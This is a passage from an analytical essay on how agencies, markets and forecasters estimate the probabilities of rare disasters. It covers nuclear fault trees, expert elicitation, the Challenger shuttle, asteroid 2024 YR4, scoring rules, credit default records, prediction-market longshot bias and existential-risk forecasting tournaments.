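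After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several critics also checked the models against history by dividing the number of past core accidents by the years that reactors had operated. They got between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 per reactor-year, whereas recent studies of American plants give between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000. Siu and colleagues reply that using a single historical rate assumes a Soviet reactor from the 1980s and a modernised American one are interchangeable. This is the reference class problem again, and they are right that a worldwide average is a poor guide to one plant. But the average is better than a fault tree for judging how often engineers overlook something, because a fault tree includes only the failures they thought of.

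### Asking experts and testing them

The Lewis group's criticisms led the NRC to collect expert judgement more carefully, according to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*. NUREG-1150 is the report number of the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five American nuclear plants. Seven panels of three to ten experts considered questions for which there was little data, such as how often coolant pump seals fail and how much pressure a containment building can take.

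The experts first practised on questions with known answers, mainly to learn how overconfident they were. They then had one to four months to study the real questions, and met to compare methods and evidence. They did not reveal their probabilities at these meetings, to avoid drifting towards agreement. An interviewer obtained each expert's probabilities in private, and the analysts averaged them with equal weights. The NRC acknowledged that its final estimates of core damage were subjective because many of the inputs were.

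Experts often find it hard to state their judgments as probabilities. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes engineers who said they had "no basis to quantify" even when they had opinions about what would happen. Others gave very low probabilities and admitted they had no idea what the numbers meant. One panel practised on far larger probabilities before estimating how often valves leak badly, which happens at rates around one in 100 million per hour, or roughly one in 11,000 per year. Another panel was asked to practise by predicting results at the 2012 Olympics, but several members refused because they thought it irrelevant.

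The NRC recommends asking experts for the extremes of their range first, because people who start from a best guess seldom move far enough from it. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the true value turned out to be 10% or 15% beyond the limit he gave, and to explain how that could have happened. If he can think of a plausible explanation, he widens the range.

Equal weights give the worst expert as much influence as the best, and so does the median, which surveys and tournaments on AI extinction usually report. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed an alternative, which he described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers ten or more test questions from the field, to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert does not. For each quantity, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%,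 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If those probabilities are accurate, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers should fall below the first value, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third.

Let *p* stand for these proportions and *s* for the proportions in which an expert's answers actually fell. The mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

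The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. For *N* questions, it is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2NI. Cooke multiplies this score by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. He gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff.

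Suppose that two experts answer ten questions. For the first expert, the true answer falls in each of the two middle gaps five times, and her calibration score is 0.55. The second expert is overconfident. The true answer falls below his lowest value three times, above his highest three times, and in each middle gap twice, so his score is 0.002. Even if his narrower ranges earn him twice her score for precision, they don't make up for his poor calibration, and she gets more than 99% of the combined weight.

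Researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions an agency cares about, so they validate the method by setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking the result on the rest. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this in 2017 for 33 studies conducted since 2006. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on a measure that combines calibration and precision. The advantage came from precision. On the questions held back, the weighted forecasts gave ranges about half as wide as the simple average did, but were somewhat less well calibrated. An agency that mainly fears being surprised might reasonably prefer the average. Ten test questions are also very weak evidence of how well an expert judges one-in-a-million events, since even a perfect expert should see only one answer in twenty above the highest value they give.

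Breaking a disaster into steps may not improve an estimate of its probability much without data or tested experts. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews how researchers estimate the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes. It describes two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues want researchers on human extinction to use structured elicitation more often, and criticize them for continuing to cite weak estimates when better ones exist.

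### The space shuttle

In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA what probability they had put on losing the vehicle in a flight. He wrote in his appendix to the commission's report that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

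The two groups disagreed partly about the reference class. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care in building the rockets might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials answered that unmanned rockets were a poor comparison because the shuttle carried people. They inferred that its chance of success was close to 1 from how safe it needed to be.

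NASA itself later reached a figure worse than the engineers'. Its safety analysts went back over the programme around 2010, using everything they had learned about its weaknesses, and put the risk of losing the crew at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. On those figures the chance of completing 25 flights without a disaster was

(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁶ ≈ 6%.

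By the end of the programme, after many repairs and redesigns, the analysts put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 90 per flight. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The analysts' estimates for the early flights benefited from hindsight, because they knew about faults that the two accidents had exposed. Those faults also show how much the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had left out.

NASA now writes limits on estimated risk into its contracts. It required the companies that carry astronauts to the International Space Station to keep the estimated risk of losing a crew below 1 in 270. Before SpaceX's first flight with astronauts in 2020, the estimate was 1 in 276. Nobody could know the risk precisely enough to distinguish those two figures, but to meet the requirement, engineers had to find and reduce the largest sources of risk.

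### An asteroid at 3%

In December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably 40 to 90 metres across with a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. Space agencies had already agreed on how they would respond to different levels of danger.

| Threshold | Agreed response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1%, and larger than about 10 m | The international network of observatories issues a warning | It did so on 29 January 2025 |
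| Over 1% within 50 years, and larger than about 50 m | Space agencies begin considering missions to deflect the asteroid | They met in early February and chose to keep observing |
| Over 10% within 20 years, and larger than about 20 m | Governments begin preparing on the ground | The asteroid never reached this level |

NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest anyone had published for an asteroid of that size. Six days later it was 0.004%. NASA calculated both figures correctly, although the rise looked like a growing danger and the fall made it seem like a false alarm.

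Astronomers knew only that in 2032 the asteroid would cross somewhere along a long, thin line. If the line were 1.3 million kilometres long, every point on it were equally likely, and the Earth covered 13,000 kilometres of it, the chance of impact would be 1%. If new observations cut the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth was still on it, the chance would rise to 3.1%. Further observations would probably shorten the line until the Earth was no longer on it, and the chance would then drop to almost nothing.

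A forecaster with coherent beliefs should not expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. At 1%, there was about a one in three chance that the next observations would leave an impact with the Earth possible and triple the estimate, and a two in three chance that they would rule it out and cut the estimate to zero, which averages out at 1%. A 3% estimate should therefore eventually collapse about 97 times in 100.

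The impact probability for the asteroid 2024 YR4 came almost entirely from measured positions and the laws of motion, which makes this the easiest case for an agency. The asteroid's size was more of a guess, because astronomers inferred it from brightness, and a dark rock reflects less light than a pale one of the same size. At 40 metres, the asteroid would not have met the agreed condition for considering a deflection mission.

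### Bands and words

Most agencies have to compare many dangers whose probabilities they don't know well. Britain's National Risk Register sorts them into five probability bands: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The probabilities cover five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for attacks. Each is for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe version of the event that planners can use to decide how many hospital beds or generators they might need. The register has put a pandemic in the 5% to 25% band, equivalent to 1% to 5.6% a year.

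Wide probability bands let officials agree on a ranking without agreeing on a number. They also hide large differences, because two disasters that would do the same damage can share a band even if one is five times as likely and so has five times the expected loss. The bottom band has no lower limit, so it includes both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-billion chance.

Intelligence analysts prefer to express probabilities in words. In 1951 an American estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American and British intelligence services now attach ranges of probability to their terms.

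| American term | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

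Defining probability terms in an appendix does little to help readers understand them. In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested a similar scale, used by the UN's climate panel, on people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so they thought "very unlikely" events were more likely than the scientists meant. Printing the numerical range beside the term each time brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

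Expressing probabilities in words also loses information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took almost 900,000 forecasts of political events and rounded each one to the middle of its verbal category. This made the forecasts less accurate, including when they used the American categories. The loss is probably greater for disasters, since both scales use a single term for everything up to 5%. A reader told that an attack has a "remote chance" cannot work out whether preventing it is worth a billion pounds.

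### How likely would it have to be?

Break-even analysis turns that last question round. An official who cannot estimate the probability of a disaster works out how high it would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself. If the precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the chance of a loss *L*, the break-even probability is

p = C/(f × L).

A measure that costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth is worth its cost if the chance was above 10/(0.1 × 10,000), or 1%, to begin with. That chance must be measured over the period the cost covers. If the $10 billion is a yearly bill, the chance must be above 1% each year. If a single payment gives 20 years of protection, the chance must be above 1% over the whole 20 years, or about 0.05% a year, ignoring discounting.

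The official then only has to judge whether the real chance is above or below 1%. If informed estimates run from 3% to 20%, the measure passes whichever is right. Warren Buffett could likewise insure California earthquakes without knowing the odds, because the price was well above what any plausible estimate of them would justify. If estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, the calculation doesn't settle whether the measure is worthwhile, but it shows that the experts need to debate whether the chance is above 1%.

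Agencies also have to judge the size of the loss, because most of it may consist of deaths. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the assistant minister Andrew Leigh, describes the usual method of valuing deaths, which starts from what people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If they would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, economists value a death prevented at $10 million. The $10 trillion loss would then correspond to a million deaths. Leigh accepts that uncertain probabilities make these calculations harder, but argues that abandoning the calculations would leave governments without a disciplined way to consider the size of the loss.

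American agencies have used break-even analysis to justify security rules since the attacks of September 2001, because they could not predict how often terrorists would strike. White House guidance from 2003 recommends it when an agency cannot quantify an important benefit. In 2008 Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation applied it to a rule that made travellers show passports or similar documents at land borders. Using a commercial model's estimate of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion in expected annual losses from terrorism, they calculated that the rule had to prevent between 7% and 13% of those losses to cover its cost. Halving the assumed risk doubled the required percentage. Nobody had measured how many attacks a document check prevents, so whether the rule could achieve that reduction was also unknown.

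The answer also depends on how large an attack the analyst assumes. John Mueller and Mark Stewart calculated in 2011 that the extra $75 billion a year the United States was spending on domestic security would be justified only if it stopped 1,667 attacks a year like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, at a benefit of $45 million each. If stopping each attack were worth $45 billion, fewer than two a year would justify the same spending. An agency that wants its rule approved therefore has a reason to choose a catastrophic example, and its critics have a reason to choose a small one. A rule may also move the loss rather than prevent it, because terrorists can switch to a less protected target.

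Officials who evaluate measures one at a time can approve too many. Suppose a $10 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, for an expected loss of $100 billion, and ten agencies each propose a $10 billion measure that would cut the remaining risk by a tenth. Each measure breaks even on its own. All ten together cost $100 billion but prevent an expected loss of only $65 billion, because they leave 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original risk.

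## What can be tested about estimates of rare events

An official who uses break-even analysis may only need to know whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above or below 1%, but even that takes a very long record to establish. If the chance is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of *n* years in a row without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 years at 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. Statisticians commonly reject a rate if it gives the observed record less than a 5% chance, so 300 years without a disaster are barely enough to rule out 1% a year. In general, *n* trials without an event cannot rule out rates below about 3/n, which is about 10% a year for a 30-year record.

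The same arithmetic limits how well calibration can test forecasters. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance. The table shows how many would happen if the true chance were 0.1%, 1% or 3%.

| Events that happen | True chance 0.1% | True chance 1% | True chance 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| One | 9% | 37% | 15% |
| Two | 0.4% | 18% | 23% |
| Three or more | 0.02% | 8% | 58% |

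A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a 1% probability will look perfectly calibrated if one of them happens, but her estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If none happens, a probability of 0.1% fits the record better than 1%.

The precision of a measured rate depends mainly on how many events the researcher has counted. Measuring a small rate to within about a fifth of its value takes roughly 100 events, which means 10,000 forecasts if the rate is 1% and 100 million if it is one in a million. These figures assume that the events are independent. When one recession can bankrupt hundreds of companies, the record contains much less information than it would if the companies failed independently.

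### What scoring rules can detect

A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if honesty earns the best expected grade. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has a 2% chance, and says so, expects a penalty of

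0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196.

If she says 10% instead, her expected score is 0.026. If she says 0%, it is 0.02, hardly worse than for the honest answer. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so an answer of 0% scores minus infinity if the event occurs.

Under both the log score and the Brier score, a forecaster who gives a rare event a lower probability than a rival loses much more when it happens than she gains each time it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster says 1%, another says one in a million, and the event happens. Under the log score, the second forecaster falls 9.2 points behind. To catch up, she needs about 920 similar questions where the event doesn't happen. Under the Brier score, she needs about 200.

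Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that F and G would each have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

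Their footnote explains where these numbers come from. Let ε be G's floor of 1%. The two forecasters differ only on the small share of questions with a true probability below ε, and only slightly even there, so F's average advantage is of order ε² under the log score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck has a far larger effect on each forecaster's results. The number of forecasts needed is proportional to the variance due to luck divided by the square of the advantage, so it is on the order of 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With the constants included, this comes to about two billion forecasts for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

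However, their F and G answer different questions. F might draw a run of near-certainties while G draws a run of coin tosses, and that luck swamps everything else. In a forecasting tournament people usually answer the same questions, and then F and G get identical scores on 99% of them. The calculation for shared questions goes as follows. On a question with true probability *p* below ε, F's expected advantage in log score is approximately p ln(p/ε) + ε − p. Averaged over all questions, this comes to

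∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + ε − p] dp = ε²/4.

The variance of the difference between their scores is approximately

∫₀^ε p [ln(p/ε)]² dp = ε²/4.

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* questions, the total advantage must be 1.645 standard deviations:

N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4), so N = 4 × 1.645²/ε² ≈ 108,000.

That is about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. The Brier score needs about 80,000 shared questions, so it no longer does worse than the log score. If the test includes only questions with a true probability below 1%, the log score needs about 1,080. All these numbers are slightly too low because the result depends on only about five events, and the normal approximation is rough for so few. An exact calculation for the log score gives about 140,000 questions, or 1,400 if all have a true probability below 1%.

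A tendency to overestimate the risk of rare events can sometimes be detected, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that it is "simply empirically undetectable". A credit analyst with 2,000 borrowers could detect it within a few years if most of the borrowers were safe and their defaults were not too closely linked. Larger overestimates can be detected sooner. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent dangers whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen, but her forecasts imply only a 5% chance of that.

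Their objection is much stronger for extinction, because nobody has 1,000 independent questions that resemble it.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who is unsure of a probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in a footnote. They also argue, less exactly, that she should report something near the top of a wide range because the log score punishes underestimates so heavily. Suppose she thinks the true chance of a danger is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 3%. The mean is about 1% and the median is 0.1%. If she faced 300 such dangers, 100 of each kind, about three would happen, so 1% is the right probability and 0.1% is far too low.

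### Default records by grade

Credit ratings group companies into classes large enough for researchers to test estimates of rare events such as default. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports, for each grade, how often companies that held it at the start of a year defaulted during that year.

| Grade | Average, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
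| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 0.00% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% | 0.00% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% | 0.05% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% | 0.17% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% | 1.72% |
| CCC and below | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% | 28.36% |

The grades rank companies well by risk of default. S&P measures this with a Gini ratio, which would be 100% if the lowest-rated companies accounted for every default and 0% if ratings carried no information. The ratio has averaged 83% over one-year horizons and 69% over seven-year horizons. But the grades are not probabilities, so default rates can't confirm or refute them as forecasts. Anyone who uses the 2.93% as a forecast for B companies is assuming that next year will be like the average year.

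If 1,000 B-rated companies each had a 2.93% chance of defaulting in a year, independently of one another, the yearly default rate would nearly always fall between 1.9% and 4.0%. The actual rate was 0.25% in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009. Defaults cluster in recessions, and 44 years of data cover thousands of companies but only a handful of recessions.

Even averages taken over many years change. Sheridan (2026), in *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings*, reports from S&P's study for 2025 that 2.31% of BBB− companies default within five years, down from 3.44% in 2019. The drop is probably partly due to the many companies S&P has rated during recent, calmer years.

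Credit ratings understated the risk of securities built from American mortgages. In a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a bank pools many debts and sells claims on the payments in order of priority. Holders of the safest claims lose money only after everyone below them has lost everything. In *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver reports that S&P gave its AAA-rated CDOs a 0.12% chance of default within five years. About 28% defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate.

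A simplified pool shows how such a large error can arise even if the estimate for each loan is right. Suppose a security loses money only if more than 20 of 100 mortgages default, and each mortgage has a 10% chance of defaulting. If they default independently, the chance of a loss is about 0.08%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a housing slump, in which 37% of borrowers default, and that 7% default otherwise. Each mortgage still has a 10% chance of defaulting, but the security loses money in almost any slump, so its chance of a loss is about 10%, or 120 times higher. The analyst mainly needs to estimate the chance of a nationwide slump, and counting thousands of mortgages from years without one barely helps.

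The long-run figures still show the failure. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate at 0.34% for AAA companies and 3.49% for AAA structured finance, the category that includes CDOs. Investors who assumed that AAA structured finance was as safe as AAA corporate debt underestimated its default rate by a factor of about ten on average, and by far more if they bought mortgage CDOs just before the crash.

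### Prices that allow for a disaster

A reasonable price can also look wrong when the rare event it reflects doesn't happen during the period studied. Mexico held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 until August 1976, and in the early 1970s deposits in pesos paid more interest than deposits in dollars. Year after year, investors allowed for a fall in the peso that didn't come. Then Mexico abandoned the fixed rate, and the peso lost more than a third of its value. Economists now call it a peso problem when a price reflects the risk of a disaster that doesn't occur in the sample, or occurs less often than investors had reason to expect.

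If investors thought the peso had a 5% chance each year of losing 40% of its value, they would want about 2 percentage points of extra interest. Even if they were right, the peg would have a 32% chance of lasting 22 years, so its lasting that long would be weak evidence that they had overestimated the risk. Catastrophe bonds are just as hard to judge. If a bond pays a spread of 6% and its model gives a 2% yearly chance of total loss, the chance of ten years without a loss is 82% if the model is right and 54% if the true rate is 6%, so a loss-free decade is only about 1.5 times as likely under the model's estimate.

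The period a default record covers therefore matters a great deal. KBRA's *Global Cumulative Default Rate Study* (2026) found that borrowers below investment grade defaulted nearly 18 times as often over ten years as investment-grade ones. But its data begin in 2011, after the worst of the financial crisis. An investor who compared bond prices with that record alone would probably conclude that lenders were demanding too much interest.

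The peso problem can also be used to defend almost any excessive fear, by pointing to a disaster that might have happened. Researchers can test this defense in samples that contain many disasters. Matthew Baron and Wei Xiong did so in *Credit Expansion and Neglected Crash Risk* (2017), using bank shares in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012. They found that bank shares were more likely to crash after bank lending had grown quickly relative to the economy. If shareholders had understood this, they would have paid less for the shares and earned more on average, even counting the crashes, but they earned less. After the largest 5% of booms, the predicted return on bank shares over the next three years was 37.3 percentage points below the return on safe investments.

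A peso problem cannot easily explain this result, since crashes missing from the sample make average returns look too high. Lending booms often happen in many countries at once, so Baron and Xiong's 20 countries do not provide 20 independent tests. Still, their evidence is good evidence that investors can neglect a serious danger for years. A low price on the risk of a disaster therefore doesn't show that investors have considered the disaster and found it unlikely.

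### Low prices and low forecasts

Prediction markets resolve thousands of contracts a month, so researchers can test their low prices against outcomes. Gamblers have long seemed to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) recounts Ali's finding that betting odds in more than 20,000 horse races exaggerated the chances of horses unlikely to win.

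Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the same bias in 588 million trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase below 10 cents would have earned if the buyer had held the contract to the end, and the result depended on how they averaged these returns.

| Method of averaging | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Implied frequency of events priced at 5 cents |
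|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | 4.0% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | 4.7% |
| Every group of related contracts counts equally | +4.1% | 5.2% |

The last column applies each return to a 5-cent price. The first result is too imprecise to rule out a return of zero, because a few heavily traded events dominate it. The third result differs from the second because Polymarket lists related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election, under a single event. Buyers of longshots earned worse returns on events with many contracts, and counting each contract separately gives those events more weight.

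Buyers of longshots lost money on politics and cryptocurrency contracts but made money on sports. They lost at every level of experience, and also in markets without reported fees, so neither inexperience nor fees can fully explain the losses. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) notes that theorists have attributed the bias to a taste for risk, misjudged probabilities and other causes, and that none of these should be assumed without evidence from the market in question.

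On these figures, Polymarket's 5-cent prices are accurate to within about one percentage point, which is good enough for many purposes. But because the figures group together all contracts priced up to 10 cents, we can learn little from them about 1-cent contracts, and nothing about dangers with a probability of one in 10,000. It would take about 10,000 independent contracts even to distinguish a true rate of 0.8% from one of 1%.

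In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million trades on the winners of sports matches on Kalshi. Prices matched results closely in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply from them near expiry. Moshrefi also examined parlays, bets that pay only if several results all occur. If three teams in separate games each have a 40% chance of winning, a parlay that pays $1 if all three win should cost about 6.4 cents (0.4³ = 0.064). Kalshi's parlays cost more than the prices of the separate bets implied, and the gap grew with the number of results. Traders overpriced the unlikely combination even though the price of each part was accurate.

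Forecasters outside markets have a much shorter record on rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term dangers to humanity. Some were experts in AI, biology or other relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the two groups had been about equally accurate on them overall.

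Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. If the three benchmark results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three would happen. But rapid progress in AI caused all three, so together they are little more evidence of poor forecasting than one such result would be.

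These results don't show which group is better at estimating the chance of extinction. In the same tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The groups' equal accuracy on 38 questions gives no reason to prefer either figure. The superforecasters' larger errors on AI benchmarks give only a weak reason to prefer the experts' figure, because a person can correctly foresee rapid progress and still misjudge whether it will cause extinction.

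### Checks that need no disaster

Researchers can check whether forecasts contradict each other without waiting for any outcome. A forum post, *Is it so much to ask*, compared questions about human extinction on the forecasting website Metaculus. One implied a 0.3% chance of extinction, while a series of questions on different kinds of disaster implied a 12.16% chance that more than 95% of people would die by 2100. The two could be consistent if only about one in 40 such disasters ended in extinction, but probably few of the forecasters had thought about that. A commenter quoted in the post points out that the forecasters had no incentive to do well on these questions. Some joked about giving low numbers because nobody would be around to score them.

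Changes in a forecast over time offer another check. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in a 2021 paper on belief movement that if a coherent forecaster starts at probability *p*, the squares of all her later changes should add up to at most p(1 − p) on average. For a forecast that starts at 5%, the limit is 0.0475. Someone who goes from 5% to 15% and back five times has a total of 0.10. She may have had an unusual run of news, but if the average across many forecasters exceeds the limit, they are overreacting. The test works even if the event never happens. It detects forecasts that move too much, but it misses a forecaster whose estimate is badly wrong and barely changes.

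Some rare events would be preceded by warning signs that can be observed sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. Suppose both groups agreed that a warning sign had a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 10% chance if it was not. If the sign appeared, the concerned group's estimate would rise to 56% and the sceptics' to 0.6%. If it did not, their estimates would fall to 12% and 0.07%.

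The groups started so far apart that they would still disagree widely. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. The sign would also be a poor test of who had been right, since the concerned group would have given it an 18% chance and the sceptics 10%. Warning signs are more useful for companies, because lenders have seen what followed when thousands of earlier borrowers asked for more time to pay, whereas the 50% and the 10% for AI are guesses.

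Conditional questions can split a distant event into steps, such as whether a technology will arrive and what will happen if it does. People can check the first step fairly soon, but the second remains untested unless the technology arrives. Conditional questions about policies are also easy to misread. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Reciprocal Scoring* with a mask mandate. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that a mandate would cut deaths by a fifth, from 500,000 to 400,000 if it is severe and from 100,000 to 80,000 if it is mild. Suppose also that the government would impose a mandate 90% of the time in a severe epidemic and 10% of the time in a mild one. A good forecaster should then expect 368,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 140,000 if there is not. The forecast is 228,000 deaths higher with a mandate because mandates are more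 likely in severe epidemics, so a reader who took the difference for the mandate's effect would wrongly conclude that it increased deaths.

Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the confusion, but no outcome can settle the question, because nobody can observe the same epidemic with and without the mandate. Their solution is reciprocal scoring. They divide people with good forecasting records into two separate groups and give larger prizes to those who more closely predict the other group's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do so too.

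A forecaster rewarded for matching other people's answers might expect them to be lazy. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, only the third outcome is stable. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article also has a reason to ignore it if she thinks the group she is trying to match hasn't seen it. This is less of a problem with large groups, because someone in the group has probably found the article. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance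 that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, an ordinary proper scoring rule or neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), forecasters under reciprocal scoring spent as much time on the questions and consulted as many sources as those under the proper rule. Karger and colleagues then had superforecasters use the method to estimate how 13 American policies would affect Covid-19 deaths, which produced a ranking of the policies while governments were still choosing among them.

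The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people work as hard as they would if their forecasts were scored against actual outcomes. That helps if more effort leads to more accurate estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does for extinction because there is so little evidence to find. They also point out that people can now look up the medians from the 2022 tournament and stay close to them. A forecaster who privately believes the probability is 10%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, earns more by saying 1%, so the method rewards forecasters for repeating a mistake they all share.

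That tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute reports that the participants who best predicted other people's views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement in general. But if most participants gave low probabilities, anyone who shared the majority's view would have found it easier to predict the others' answers, whether or not the majority was right.

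## What markets can and cannot say about human extinction

A credit default swap on CoreWeave has an informative price because the buyer collects if CoreWeave defaults. Suppose an exchange listed a contract that pays $1 million if humanity goes extinct by 2050. Nobody would be alive to collect, so even a buyer who was certain of extinction would pay nothing for it. A seller would accept almost any price because she would never have to pay. The contract would trade at close to zero whether people thought the chance of extinction was 0.1% or 90%.

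The formula for risk-neutral probabilities, pm/(pm + 1 − p), gives the same answer. Here *p* is the real-world probability of the event, and *m* is the relative value of money if it happens. Money is worth nothing after extinction, so *m* is 0 and the formula gives 0 for every *p* below 1.

In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin of the investment research firm BCA Research put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%. He still advised investors to "stay bullish on stocks" for the next 12 months. Such a war would make every asset worthless, he reasoned, so investors should own whatever would do best if it didn't happen. Suppose a share will be worth $110 in a year without a war, and its current price, deposited in a bank, will grow to $103. With a 10% chance of war, the expected values are $99 and $92.70. The share's expected value is about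 7% higher, as it would be if the chance of war were zero or 50%.

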